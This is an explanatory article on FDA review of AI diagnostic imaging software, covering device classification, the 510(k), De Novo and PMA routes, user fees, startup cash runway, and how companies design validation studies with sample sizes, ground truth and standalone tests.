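# FDA review of AI diagnostic imaging software and how long timelines can end startups

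## What the FDA regulates and why startups depend on its decision

In the United States, software that reads medical images to find or diagnose disease is a medical device. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs, devices and food, before selling it for that use. More than 500 companies now have this permission for a product that uses AI. Many of them are small and depend on investors' money. For them, the timing of the FDA's decision can matter nearly as much as the outcome, because they have to pay salaries while they wait.

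### When software becomes a device

Whether software is legally a medical device depends on its intended use and hardly at all on how it works. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers instruments, machines and similar articles, and their components, if they are intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA warns manufacturers that a product's labeling, promotion and use can each bring it under this definition. A "for research only" label in a startup's manual therefore doesn't keep its program from being a medical device if its sales staff promise hospitals that the program finds tumors.

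In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some health software from the category of medical devices. Programs that only store and display scans are no longer devices, as MedTech Dive reported, though programs that enhance the images or take measurements from them still are. The Act also excluded some "clinical decision support", software that advises clinicians. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on January 29, lists four conditions that a program must meet to be excluded. It must not analyze a medical image or a signal from a test or sensor. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a lab result or a written report, and give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the reasons for the advice instead of relying on it.

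Image-reading software fails the first condition, so it counts as a device even if it meets the other three. The FDA's definition of medical images includes X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology slides, skin photographs, and any picture taken for another purpose but analyzed for a medical one. Its examples of devices include software that judges from an image whether a skin lesion is malignant, and software that distinguishes strokes caused by bleeding from those caused by a blockage.

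Adding one function to a program can change whether the FDA enforces device rules against it. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce those rules against a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided that the clinician reviews the draft and the suggestion follows clinical guidelines. If the program also analyzes the scan to produce the findings, the FDA will treat it as a device. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the text-only case reverses the agency's 2022 position and gives language models more opportunity. He expected little effect on traditional products that analyze images directly.

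The FDA has not settled how to review generative AI, such as a model that writes an entire report from an image. Such a model counts as a device because it analyzes the image. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comment on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward.

### Three jobs for image-reading software

Most diagnostic imaging products do one of three jobs, and the field names them with abbreviations that begin with CAD, for computer-aided.

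Computer-aided detection (CADe) software might, for example, draw a box around a spot on an X-ray that may be a cavity, and the dentist decides whether it is one. The federal regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers software that marks or highlights parts of a radiology image that may show something abnormal, and it gives breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules and dental decay as examples. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported in September that the FDA had cleared a newer CADe product, DeepHealth's chest X-ray software. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks.

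Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software characterizes abnormalities. For example, it might estimate how likely a suspicious lump on a breast scan is to be cancer, and the radiologist considers that estimate when deciding whether to order a biopsy. Some products combine detection with diagnosis.

Computer-aided triage (CADt) changes the order in which radiologists read scans. For example, an emergency department might have forty scans waiting, including the head CT of a man who fell off a ladder. If the software flags a probable bleed on his CT, it alerts the radiologist, who reads that scan first and then the other thirty-nine. If the software misses a bleed, the scan waits its normal turn, roughly as it would have without the software.

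The same model could in principle support any of the three claims. The company chooses which one to make, and that choice affects how much evidence it needs.

### The device center and its risk classes

The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) handles all of this. Its staff answer companies' questions about planned studies, review applications, write guidance, and track recalls and malfunction reports for devices in use. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities* that the center received more than 21,700 submissions in 2025 and authorized 5,640 applications to market a new or changed device. She presumed that much of the difference consists of requests for advice and for permission to run studies, along with some applications that the center turned down.

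The center sorts devices into three classes by risk:

- Class I holds the simplest devices, such as elastic bandages. The FDA puts 47% of devices here and exempts 95% of those from premarket review.
- Class II, with 43% of devices, is for moderate risk. Powered wheelchairs are an example.
- Class III, the remaining 10%, takes in devices that sustain life, are implants, or could cause unreasonable harm, such as pacemakers.

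Nearly all image-reading software is now in class II. A wrong answer can do serious harm, but a clinician normally reviews the software's output before it affects a patient's care.

A device's class largely decides which permission a company must get. **Clearance**, also called a 510(k) after the section of the statute, means the FDA agrees that a device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. A **De Novo grant** is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. **Approval**, in the strict sense, means premarket approval (PMA) and is for class III devices. The company must show, with what the FDA calls valid scientific evidence, reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. "Authorization" here means any of the three.

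The press and some specialists often call any FDA authorization an "approval", as in Applied Radiation Oncology's headline *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) counted 950 authorized AI devices up to June 2024, of which 924 had clearances, 22 had De Novo grants and four had approvals. The difference matters to investors and hospitals judging a company, because a clearance means that the FDA accepted a comparison with an earlier product, which is weaker than a finding of direct proof of effectiveness. "FDA registered" means even less, since the FDA says that registering a facility and listing its devices does not imply authorization of either.

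### How many AI devices there are

The FDA announced that it had authorized more than 1,300 AI devices by the end of 2025, and a later count put that total at more than 1,400. Both figures come from the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency compiles the list mainly by searching published decision summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is incomplete. It adds devices late when their summaries come out late, so any count should include the date it was taken.

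*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, as of October 15, 2026, held 1,614 authorizations from September 1995 to June 2026. Of these, 1,433 dated from before the end of 2025. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026), published in July, reports 1,430 through the end of 2025. Late additions to the list probably explain the difference of three.

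Alshahrani counted 18 authorizations in 2016, 114 in 2020, 235 in 2024 and a record 335 in 2025. Another 181 followed in the first half of 2026, and that count will rise as the FDA fills in recent months. Radiology, the specialty of medical imaging, accounted for 254 of the 335 in 2025 and about three quarters of the whole list.

| Lead review panel | 510(k) clearance | De Novo grant | PMA | Total |
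|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,212 | 9 | 9 | 1,230 |
| Cardiovascular | 144 | 6 | 4 | 154 |
| Neurology | 69 | 4 | 0 | 73 |
| All others | 128 | 21 | 8 | 157 |
| All AI devices to June 2026 | 1,553 | 40 | 21 | 1,614 |

Clearances make up 96.2% of the total and 98.5% within radiology. Two years earlier, Sivakumar and colleagues found an overall share of 97%. One reason may be that radiology has had AI-type devices for a long time (the first on the list, for mammograms, dates from 1998), so a newcomer can usually find a predicate. A single De Novo grant can also make many later clearances possible. In 2018 the FDA granted one for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blockage of a large brain artery, and 27 manufacturers have since received 85 clearances in the category it created.

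These totals overstate the number of products that diagnose anything. Each entry is an authorization, and a company gets a new entry for each new version, so the 1,614 entries cover 1,195 distinct devices by Alshahrani's estimate. Aidoc, which makes triage software, has 35 entries for six product names. In addition, 399 entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI, mostly for jobs like reducing noise, and 466 more are listed under two general codes for image processing. Software that finds, triages or diagnoses disease probably makes up a minority of even the radiology entries.

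The same data do show that small companies pass FDA review. Of the 559 manufacturers on the list, 325 have a single entry, and 87 received their first entry in 2025.

### Runway, burn and the sale that has to wait

A venture-funded company sells shares to investors in rounds, usually a year or two apart, and spends the money on building something that will persuade the next investors to pay a higher price. Two numbers describe its position. Burn is net spending per month, what goes out minus what comes in. Runway is the number of months until the cash is gone, so

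runway = cash ÷ burn.

Suppose a startup has $9 million in the bank, spends $550,000 a month and earns $50,000 a month from a research partnership. Its burn is $500,000 a month, which gives it 18 months of runway. Raising a round might take six months, so it needs good news by about month 12, and it plans on an FDA decision in month 11. If the decision comes in month 17 instead, the company burns another $3 million while it waits. Worse, it spends those six months trying to raise money without the decision investors most want to hear about. It could stretch its cash with layoffs, but these would include the engineers and regulatory staff who answer the FDA's questions.

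An ordinary software startup can release a rough version, charge for it, and show investors the revenue. An imaging company usually can't, because the FDA must authorize a non-exempt device before the manufacturer can market it. A hospital may use an unauthorized device in a study, but if the study needs the FDA's permission, only sites named in the application may have the device. The company can therefore show investors accuracy figures, letters from interested hospitals and perhaps a pilot, but not American customers who pay to use the software for diagnosis.

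Before the FDA's decision, a company can earn some money by selling abroad where another regulator has authorized the product, charging fees for research, or starting with a product that is not a device, such as a text-only report summarizer. Each option takes some staff away from the main product.

### Does the wait kill good companies?

Founders and investors often say that the FDA's timeline puts good companies out of business. A slow review can keep a useful tool from patients, but a hurried one can let a bad tool through. Their claim is hard to test because the FDA's list includes only successful applications. Denied applications do not appear in the agency's public search results, as Fitzgerald notes, and the FDA keeps the existence of its study permissions confidential. A startup that closes before it files anything may leave no regulatory record.

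The remaining evidence is mostly the word of the people involved, who have reasons to prefer one explanation. It is easier to tell shareholders that the regulator was too slow than that hospitals did not want the product. The founder may still be right. To find out, one would have to know when the company filed, when its money ran out, how much of the wait it spent on its own studies and corrections, and whether the software worked. Even then, no document could settle whether anyone would have bought the product if the authorization had arrived on the first day.

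Comparing failed startups can help show whether the FDA's timeline caused a closure. If companies that got authorization still failed for lack of customers, a faster review would not have saved them, and it is less likely to have saved similar companies. If a company had accurate software and signed buyers but closed while its application was pending, the timeline is a much more likely cause.

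## Choosing the claim and the route to market

A company sets much of its own timeline when it writes the intended use statement, the short passage in the application that describes what the software does, on which images, and for which patients and clinicians. The wording largely determines which regulation applies, whether a predicate exists, what studies the company must run and how long the review is likely to take. Changing a few words can add a reader study or turn a 510(k) into a De Novo request.

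### One algorithm, several claims

Suppose a startup has trained a neural network on CT scans of the head. For each scan, it produces the probability of bleeding in or around the brain and a map of where the blood seems to be. The startup can describe this algorithm in several ways. The relevant rules are in sections 892.2050 to 892.2090 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the eCFR, the government's online edition, has their current text.

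The triage claim needs the least evidence of the four main ones. The startup would write that its software notifies clinicians of head CTs with suspected bleeding, and section 892.2080 would apply. That section forbids the software to remove scans from the reading queue or mark a location on the original image, so the startup would have to leave out its map. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* database covers only time-sensitive imaging, so triage is a poor fit for a slow-growing tumor.

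In return, the startup doesn't have to prove that radiologists become more accurate. It has to report a standalone test and show that the triage is effective, for instance because clinicians review flagged scans sooner. *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, by the device software consultancy Innolitics, lists the usual measures as sensitivity (the share of bleeds the software flags), specificity (the share of bleed-free scans it does not flag) and time to notification. The FDA cleared CuraCloud's CuraRad-ICH by this route in April 2020, under section 892.2080 (FDA, 2020).

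If the startup wants to display its map, it can make a detection claim under section 892.2070. The software may then outline the suspected bleed, but the startup must show that clinicians read better with it than without it. The regulation accepts standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable", but Innolitics lists a reader study as the expected evidence. The section also excludes triage and diagnosis, so a product that both outlines bleeds and reorders the worklist must meet two sets of requirements.

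Software that finds a bleed and also characterizes it, such as by naming its type, falls under section 892.2090, which covers combined detection and diagnosis. The startup must show that the software improves detection or diagnosis by the clinicians it names as users. The readers in its study must match those users in training, certification and years of experience, so a startup that wants to sell to emergency physicians has to test the software with them. It must also measure how accurately the software locates findings. A narrower section, 892.2060, covers software that only characterizes lesions suspicious for cancer. It would suit a program that scores a nodule after a radiologist has found it on a chest X-ray.

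The most ambitious claim is autonomous reading, in which the software declares a scan free of bleeding and no radiologist looks at it. None of these sections covers that claim. Triage software may not take scans out of the queue, and neither detection software nor combined detection and diagnosis software may replace the clinician's review. The startup would need a De Novo grant or a PMA, and it would have to prove much more, because no one would catch the software's misses. The FDA has authorized autonomous diagnosis elsewhere, granting a De Novo in 2018 for IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's reading.

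A more modest option is software that only measures the volume of a bleed the radiologist has already identified. The startup can then probably use section 892.2050, on image management and processing, which Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050* lists as class II. For software with quantitative outputs, the consultancy's testing guide emphasizes accuracy compared with manual measurement. In June 2026 the FDA added a related section for machine-learning software that produces measurements and has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). That rule calls for objective performance measures, such as the overlap between the software's outline and a reference outline, and requires the labeling to include a version history.

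A startup short of cash has an obvious reason to begin with triage or measurement and add the harder claims later, but its marketing then has to stay within the narrow claim, even though buyers may want software that shows where a bleed is. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which nearly a fifth of the AI devices on the US market advertised capabilities that their authorizations did not cover.

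### The 510(k) test, step by step

In a 510(k), the FDA decides whether the new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. Suppose the startup makes the triage claim and names CuraRad-ICH as its predicate. The reviewer then works through five questions:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? The FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH, so it qualifies.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? Both alert clinicians to suspected bleeds on head CT. Small differences, such as a different range of scanners, usually don't change the intended use. If the startup's software also outlined the bleed, this predicate would no longer work, and the startup would have to find one among detection products.
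3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? Probably not, since the startup trained a different network on different data.
4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? For both products the reviewer wants to know how many bleeds the software misses, how many false alerts it sends and how quickly the alerts arrive. A new network changes the answers but not the questions.
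5. Are the test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

If the intended use is new, or the technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the FDA finds the device "not substantially equivalent". The device is then class III by default, even if its risk is low, unless the company obtains a De Novo grant.

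Most of the software described here must match an earlier product and also meet special controls, which are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of class II device. This weakens critics' objection to the 510(k) that the earlier product may not have been very good. A detection product, for example, has to improve its readers' performance even if its predicate is mediocre. The startup's test data must also include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other illnesses or scans from different machines, to estimate accuracy in each group.

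Predicates turn over quickly. Almarie and colleagues examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA had listed for 2024 at the time of their study, 159 of which had 510(k) clearances. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. The devices cited 141 different primary predicates, and only 14 of these were cited by more than one device. About a third of the predicates (50 of 141) were not AI devices. A new applicant therefore tends to compare its device with a recent product, which was itself compared with an earlier one. Even if each comparison is sound, the last device in the chain may differ a good deal from the first. Almarie and colleagues warn that this mix of predicates could make it harder to trace safety problems across related products.

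### How a De Novo opens a category

When no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request De Novo classification. It has to identify the risks of the new type of device and propose ways to control them. The FDA grants the request and puts the device in class I or II if it decides that general controls, which apply to all devices, and special controls written for this type give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

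The startup Viz.ai built a triage program that looked for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain and alerted stroke specialists. No such device was on the market, so the company filed a De Novo request, which the FDA granted on February 13, 2018. The agency later added the new category to its regulations as section 892.2080 through an order in the Federal Register (FDA, 2020). The category covers triage of time-sensitive radiology images in general, so a company with software for brain bleeds could name the stroke program as its predicate.

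A device can serve as a predicate as soon as the FDA grants its De Novo request, so competitors did not need to wait the two years it took for the regulation to be published. Many have since entered the category.

The first company with a new type of device has to work out with the FDA what proof is enough, and later companies can use the result. The first company's review also generally takes longer. Almarie and colleagues found that in 2024 the median time from submission to decision was 372 days for De Novo devices and 151 days for 510(k)s. The De Novo figure is based on only nine devices, but the gap is large. A startup that burns $500,000 a month would spend about $3.6 million over the extra 221 days.

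The pioneer can sell while the others are still testing, and the special controls probably resemble the studies it has already done. But it gets no exclusive right to the category except through any patents it holds, so a cautious founder might reasonably prefer to be second.

Small companies are still often the first to seek authorization for a new type of device. According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, small businesses made up 81% of De Novo submitters and 51% of 510(k) submitters. The agency received 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests in fiscal 2025.

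### Premarket approval

PMA is for class III devices, where general and special controls can't give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness. The company can't rely on a predicate, so it usually has to run clinical studies, and the FDA also examines how the company makes the device.

Imaging software rarely goes through premarket approval now, and all 168 devices in the 2024 group were class II. Premarket approval was once normal for detection software. Programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms were in class III until January 2020, when the FDA moved them into class II, along with similar software for breast ultrasound, lung nodules and tooth decay. The software's risks had not changed, but by then the FDA had enough experience with it to write special controls.

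An approved product also costs more to change, because significant modifications require a PMA supplement with its own fee and review. This process suits a pacemaker better than a neural network that its developers want to retrain every year.

### What the FDA charges

Companies pay the FDA a user fee with each application. Rates for fiscal 2027, which runs from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027, are about 10% higher than the year before, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

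| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Median days to decision, AI devices in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 | 151 |
| De Novo grant | $191,020 | $47,755 | 372 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 | No devices that year |

To get the lower rates, a company must first qualify with the FDA as a small business, which requires gross receipts or sales of $100 million or less, a limit nearly every startup meets. A company that sends its 510(k) through an accredited outside reviewer owes the FDA no application fee, though the reviewer charges its own. A company that can't tell which class its device belongs to can file a request for classification information, called a 513(g), for $8,596, or $4,298 at the small-business rate.

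Most companies must also pay $13,785 a year to register their establishment. That fee rose by a fifth in fiscal 2027. It has no small-business rate, but the FDA may waive it for a small business in financial hardship, except for the first registration.

For a small company, the application fee is rarely the main expense. It would pay about $40,600 more in fees for a De Novo than for a 510(k), an amount the startup above would spend in two and a half days.

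### The decision-support exemption

A founder cannot avoid any of the three routes by calling software that reads scans decision support. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision support software only if it meets four conditions, and the first excludes software that analyzes medical images, however cautious its advice or clear its explanations. The FDA guidance of January 29, 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, applies this condition broadly and counts both measuring a structure and identifying normal anatomy as analysis.

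The bleed alert would also fail the condition that clinicians can check the reasons for its advice, because the FDA thinks they are unlikely to be able to when the decision is urgent.

Software that works only from text can more easily stay outside the device category. Under the guidance, a radiologist's written finding, such as a suspicious breast lesion with its standard risk category, counts as ordinary medical information. So does a summary of an authorized detection program's output, such as the number of marks it made. A company could therefore build a text tool on top of someone else's authorized image reader without the tool being a device, if the tool meets the other three conditions.

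The guidance is not binding, but the condition about images is in the statute, so the FDA can't remove it by revising the guidance. The agency can reduce the requirements in other ways, and it has received a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review.

### What Breakthrough designation gives

A Breakthrough Device designation is an earlier and much smaller step than authorization, though companies often announce it in terms that a casual reader could confuse with one. The FDA grants it to devices that could diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively, and that meet at least one further test, such as having no authorized alternative. The company gets more frequent discussions with reviewers, including on study design, and priority when it files.

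A device with the FDA's Breakthrough designation still has to go through a 510(k), De Novo or PMA before it can be sold. The designation doesn't lower the standard of evidence or guarantee a decision date. For a startup, its most useful benefit is probably early agreement with the FDA on a study, because a badly designed study can cause a longer delay than a slow review.

Most devices with an FDA Breakthrough Device designation have not reached the market. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), a press release by the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, 16% of designated devices have ever received FDA authorization, and the company has clearances for two of its own four. The 16% is not a success rate, because the total includes devices too new to have finished their studies and others that their makers may have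 dropped. Still, it suggests that investors should not value a designation as though authorization were likely to follow soon.

### Where the boundary is now

The categories date from when a typical product looked for one disease. Developers can now train one network to look for dozens, and they have fitted it into the old categories by making many narrow claims.

In November 2026, Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) reported a clearance for software that flags nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including a perforated bowel, air around the lung, and an aortic aneurysm of 5 cm or more. It is the company's third triage device, and the three together cover 26 findings. Each device's findings had their own definitions and performance testing, so a broad product still requires a lot of separate evidence. The new device is for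 adults aged 22 and over, and its chest findings apply only when the scan includes that part of the chest.

Aidoc has moved in the same direction. It builds its products on a foundation model called CARE.

DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, shows how a product built on a foundation model can get through a 510(k). *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly among the first cleared chest X-ray products of this kind. The US claim is ordinary detection of nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the middle of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. The clearance doesn't cover the model's other abilities. The same model already analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year for European customers, according to Imaging Technology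 News. DeepHealth hopes to add findings faster because the model already exists, but it will need evidence for each new claim.

Report drafting is harder to divide up like this. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covered Aidoc's designation in June for First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. Harrison.ai announced its own on November 27, for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier scans and the patient's history. Radiologists are meant to edit and approve the draft in both cases.

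Harrison.ai's early results are encouraging but limited. In a pilot reader study, radiologists finished their reports in about half the time when they saw a draft. In an internal validation on 14 important findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. These figures don't measure how often a radiologist would accept a mistake in a draft, which is the product's main risk.

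As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorized any software that drafts a full report from the image. Harrison.ai states that its product is investigational and has no clearance or approval. The agency's public list is updated late, so it could be missing a very recent authorization.

The existing categories suggest why this is taking time. A triage company chooses its nine findings and tests only those, but a chest X-ray report may mention almost anything, including findings that are absent. If the draft says "no fracture", the company is in effect claiming that its software can rule out fractures. An applicant could limit the draft to a fixed list of findings and argue that this is detection and diagnosis under section 892.2090. A company that wants open-ended text will more likely need a De Novo, which would set the special controls that its rivals follow.

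The rules may become clearer in 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft on what to submit for AI-enabled devices. A company that files before then has to agree with its reviewers, case by case, on what evidence is needed, but waiting for the guidance uses up cash.

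## Designing the studies that prove the software works

Whichever route a company takes, it has to agree with the FDA on what will count as proof and then produce it. The startup with software for brain bleeds needs a standalone test, which scores the software with no clinician involved, and perhaps a reader study, in which clinicians read the same scans with and without it. The software can process thousands of scans overnight, but getting the scans and establishing what they show takes months.

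### Asking the FDA first

A pre-submission is a formal request for the FDA's feedback on plans for a study or an application. The company describes its device, the intended use and the proposed study, and asks specific questions. The startup might ask whether a panel of three neuroradiologists is good enough to decide which scans contain a bleed. It can request a written answer, with or without a meeting afterward.

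Under its guidance on the program, the FDA (2025) aims to send written feedback within 70 days and usually holds an hour-long meeting between day 70 and day 75. The company then has 15 days to send draft minutes, and the FDA may take another 30 to return its edits. A company that wants an agreed record before it pays for a study could therefore wait four months. The FDA won't design the study or review the data in advance, and it is unlikely to comment on anything new that the company brings to the meeting. Its feedback is also not a promise, because reviewers can raise new questions once they see the whole application.

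A company can waste a pre-submission by asking too much or too soon. The FDA finds it hard to cover more than three or four substantial topics in one request, and it says the most effective requests have no more than 7 to 10 questions. If the company later changes the intended use, advice about testing may no longer apply. The agency also recommends one request at a time for each device. Kintsugi, a startup whose software analyzed speech for signs of depression, made four requests. Four in a row would mean 280 days of waiting. The bleed startup, which spends $500,000 a month, would spend about $4.6 million in that time, though it could use the wait to collect scans.

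Asking is still usually worthwhile because the published guidance leaves a lot open. According to Innolitics' *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022), a commentary the consultancy has since updated, the FDA's expectations for clinical studies of detection software still varied significantly in early 2024. Innolitics sells help with these applications, so it has some reason to stress the uncertainty.

### How many scans the study needs

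Before approaching hospitals, the company has to decide how many scans to collect. The number depends on whether it wants to prove sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software flags) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged).

Suppose a company has software that finds breast cancer on screening mammograms. It believes the true sensitivity is 90% and wants to show that it exceeds 85%. Any study gives only an estimate, so the company needs enough cancers for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 85%. A standard formula gives the number:

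n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 363

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 95% interval. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the study has an 80% chance of succeeding if the true sensitivity is 90%.

Only women with cancer count toward the 363, because sensitivity is measured only in them. Screening finds roughly 5 cancers in every 1,000 exams, so the company would need about 72,600 consecutive exams (363 ÷ 0.005). A study of a more common disease would need far fewer. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) studied CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. About 10.7% of the scans showed one, so 363 positive cases would take about 3,400 consecutive scans.

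A study with 363 cancers has a one-in-five chance of failing even if the software is as good as the company hoped. If the company overestimated its software and the true sensitivity is 88%, the same study would succeed only about 35% of the time, and the company would need 1,053 cancers to get back to an 80% chance of success. Startups tend to base their sensitivity estimates on early results from one or two friendly hospitals, and those results are likely to be too high.

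Few startups can pay for 72,600 exams, so most use an enriched retrospective set, which combines several hundred known cancers from hospital archives with a similar number of healthy scans. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on reader studies for detection software, permits such sets and states that a trial in ordinary practice may be impractical when a disease is very rare. Some companies, including the maker of the skin-lesion device MelaFind, have still run prospective trials, which collect data from new patients as they arrive.

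An enriched set can't show how often a flag would be right in actual screening. Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the set contains 363 cancers and 363 healthy scans. It flags about 327 of the cancers and 36 of the healthy scans, so nine flags in ten are correct. In 1,000 real screening exams, it would flag four or five cancers and about 100 healthy women, so only about one flag in 23 would be correct. A radiologist who sees 22 false alarms for every correct flag may start to ignore the software's flags, and the study wouldn't detect this.

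Archives may also lack the cancers that every radiologist missed. If the company adds difficult cases, the software may look more helpful than it would be in ordinary practice. Old scans can't show whether the software would help patients get treatment sooner or live longer, because the doctors made their decisions years ago.

### Collecting scans from several hospitals

Test scans should come from patients and machines like those the product will encounter after it goes on sale. In its guidance on 510(k)s for detection software, the FDA suggests collecting consecutive cases at each hospital, which means taking every eligible scan in order. The company may add cases that clinicians find hard, but it may not choose cases according to how well its software reads them.

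Each scan needs accompanying data, including the scanner's make and model, the settings, and the patient's age, sex and other illnesses. If the startup wants its label to cover CT scanners from four manufacturers, it should show results for each or give a sound technical argument that the machines produce similar images. A hospital may not buy the software if the label doesn't cover its scanner.

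Getting the images from hospitals usually takes the most time. Each hospital has its own lawyers, privacy officers and ethics board, and its staff have to search the archive, remove patients' names and export the files with the technical details intact, all around their normal work.

A common mistake is to get the positive cases from one place and the healthy ones from another. If all the bleeds come from a trauma center and all the clean scans from an outpatient clinic, the software might score well by recognizing the clinic's scanner. The company might not notice the problem until a reviewer asked for results by site, and it would then have to start collecting again.

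Foreign scans can be cheaper, but the company has to show that they reflect American patients and medical practice. This affects many applicants, since non-US companies accounted for 97 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, according to Almarie and colleagues.

### Keeping the test data apart

Software nearly always does better on scans it was trained on, so developers must test it on different ones. The training and test data can easily overlap by accident. A patient with a head injury may have three CTs in a week, and if two go into the training data and the third into the test set, the software is tested on an injury it was trained on. Companies avoid this by keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set or, better still, by reserving all the scans from some hospitals for testing.

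Repeated testing on the same cases can inflate a product's measured sensitivity. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its software on the same 363 cancers and keeps the best one. If every version has a true sensitivity of 90% and they make unrelated errors, the best one will score above 92% on average through luck alone. The FDA therefore discourages companies from reusing test data, and it wants new cases if the developers have retrained the software since the last test.

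A company that reuses test cases should draw them at random from a growing pool, limit how often it uses each one, and log every access. It should also show developers only summary results and report the new and reused cases separately. These rules are hard on a company of twelve people, because the engineer who best understands the software's mistakes isn't allowed to look at them.

### Setting the ground truth

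Someone has to decide what each test scan really shows. For breast cancer, the answer can come from a biopsy, another laboratory test, a later scan or the patient's subsequent medical history. Doctors don't take a biopsy to confirm a brain bleed, so the startup would probably ask a panel of neuroradiologists. The startup must set the procedure before the test begins, including how it will settle disagreements, and tell the FDA how many experts took part, how experienced they were and what information they had.

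Expert time is the main cost. Three neuroradiologists who each spend five minutes per scan on 726 scans would work about 180 hours in total, and would have to fit this around their clinical jobs. If the software also outlines the bleed, the experts have to draw outlines too, which takes longer.

Errors in the reference limit the score that any software can get. If 5% of the scans that the expert panel calls positive contain no bleed, perfect software would leave those scans unflagged, and the study would report its sensitivity as 95%. The panel also looks at the same image as the software, so a scan with a bleed too faint for anyone to see counts as healthy.

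Biopsies have a different weakness, because doctors take them mainly from patients already suspected of having cancer. A study that includes only biopsied patients therefore leaves out most healthy people and probably the subtlest cancers. The FDA asks companies to explain how they handled such gaps and to account for disagreement among the experts when calculating confidence intervals.

### The standalone test

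When the scans and reference answers are ready, the company runs the software on the scans and counts how often its output matches the answers. For a triage product, this can be as simple as checking whether the software flagged the right scans. Software that marks a location needs a rule for what counts as a hit. The company might require the software's outline to overlap the expert's by at least half, measured as the area the outlines share divided by the total area they cover. An overlap of 40% would then be a miss, but it would be a hit if the threshold were 30%. The FDA wants companies to set the rule in advance and report how the results change under other thresholds.

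Most of these programs produce a probability, and the company chooses the cutoff above which the software flags a scan. A lower cutoff catches more bleeds but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the trade-off in one number, the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased scan higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

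*Comp2Comp* (2026) describes a typical standalone test of FDA-cleared software that measures the width of the abdominal aorta on CT to help find aneurysms. The team used one scan from each of 258 patients at four institutions. Of these patients, 94 had an aneurysm, a much higher share than in the general population. Three radiologists measured each aorta, and the average of their measurements was the reference. The team had decided beforehand that the software's average error must be no more than 2.0 mm, and it was 1.58 mm, with a 95% interval from 1.38 to 1.80 mm. The software also agreed with the radiologists almost exactly as closely as they agreed with one another.

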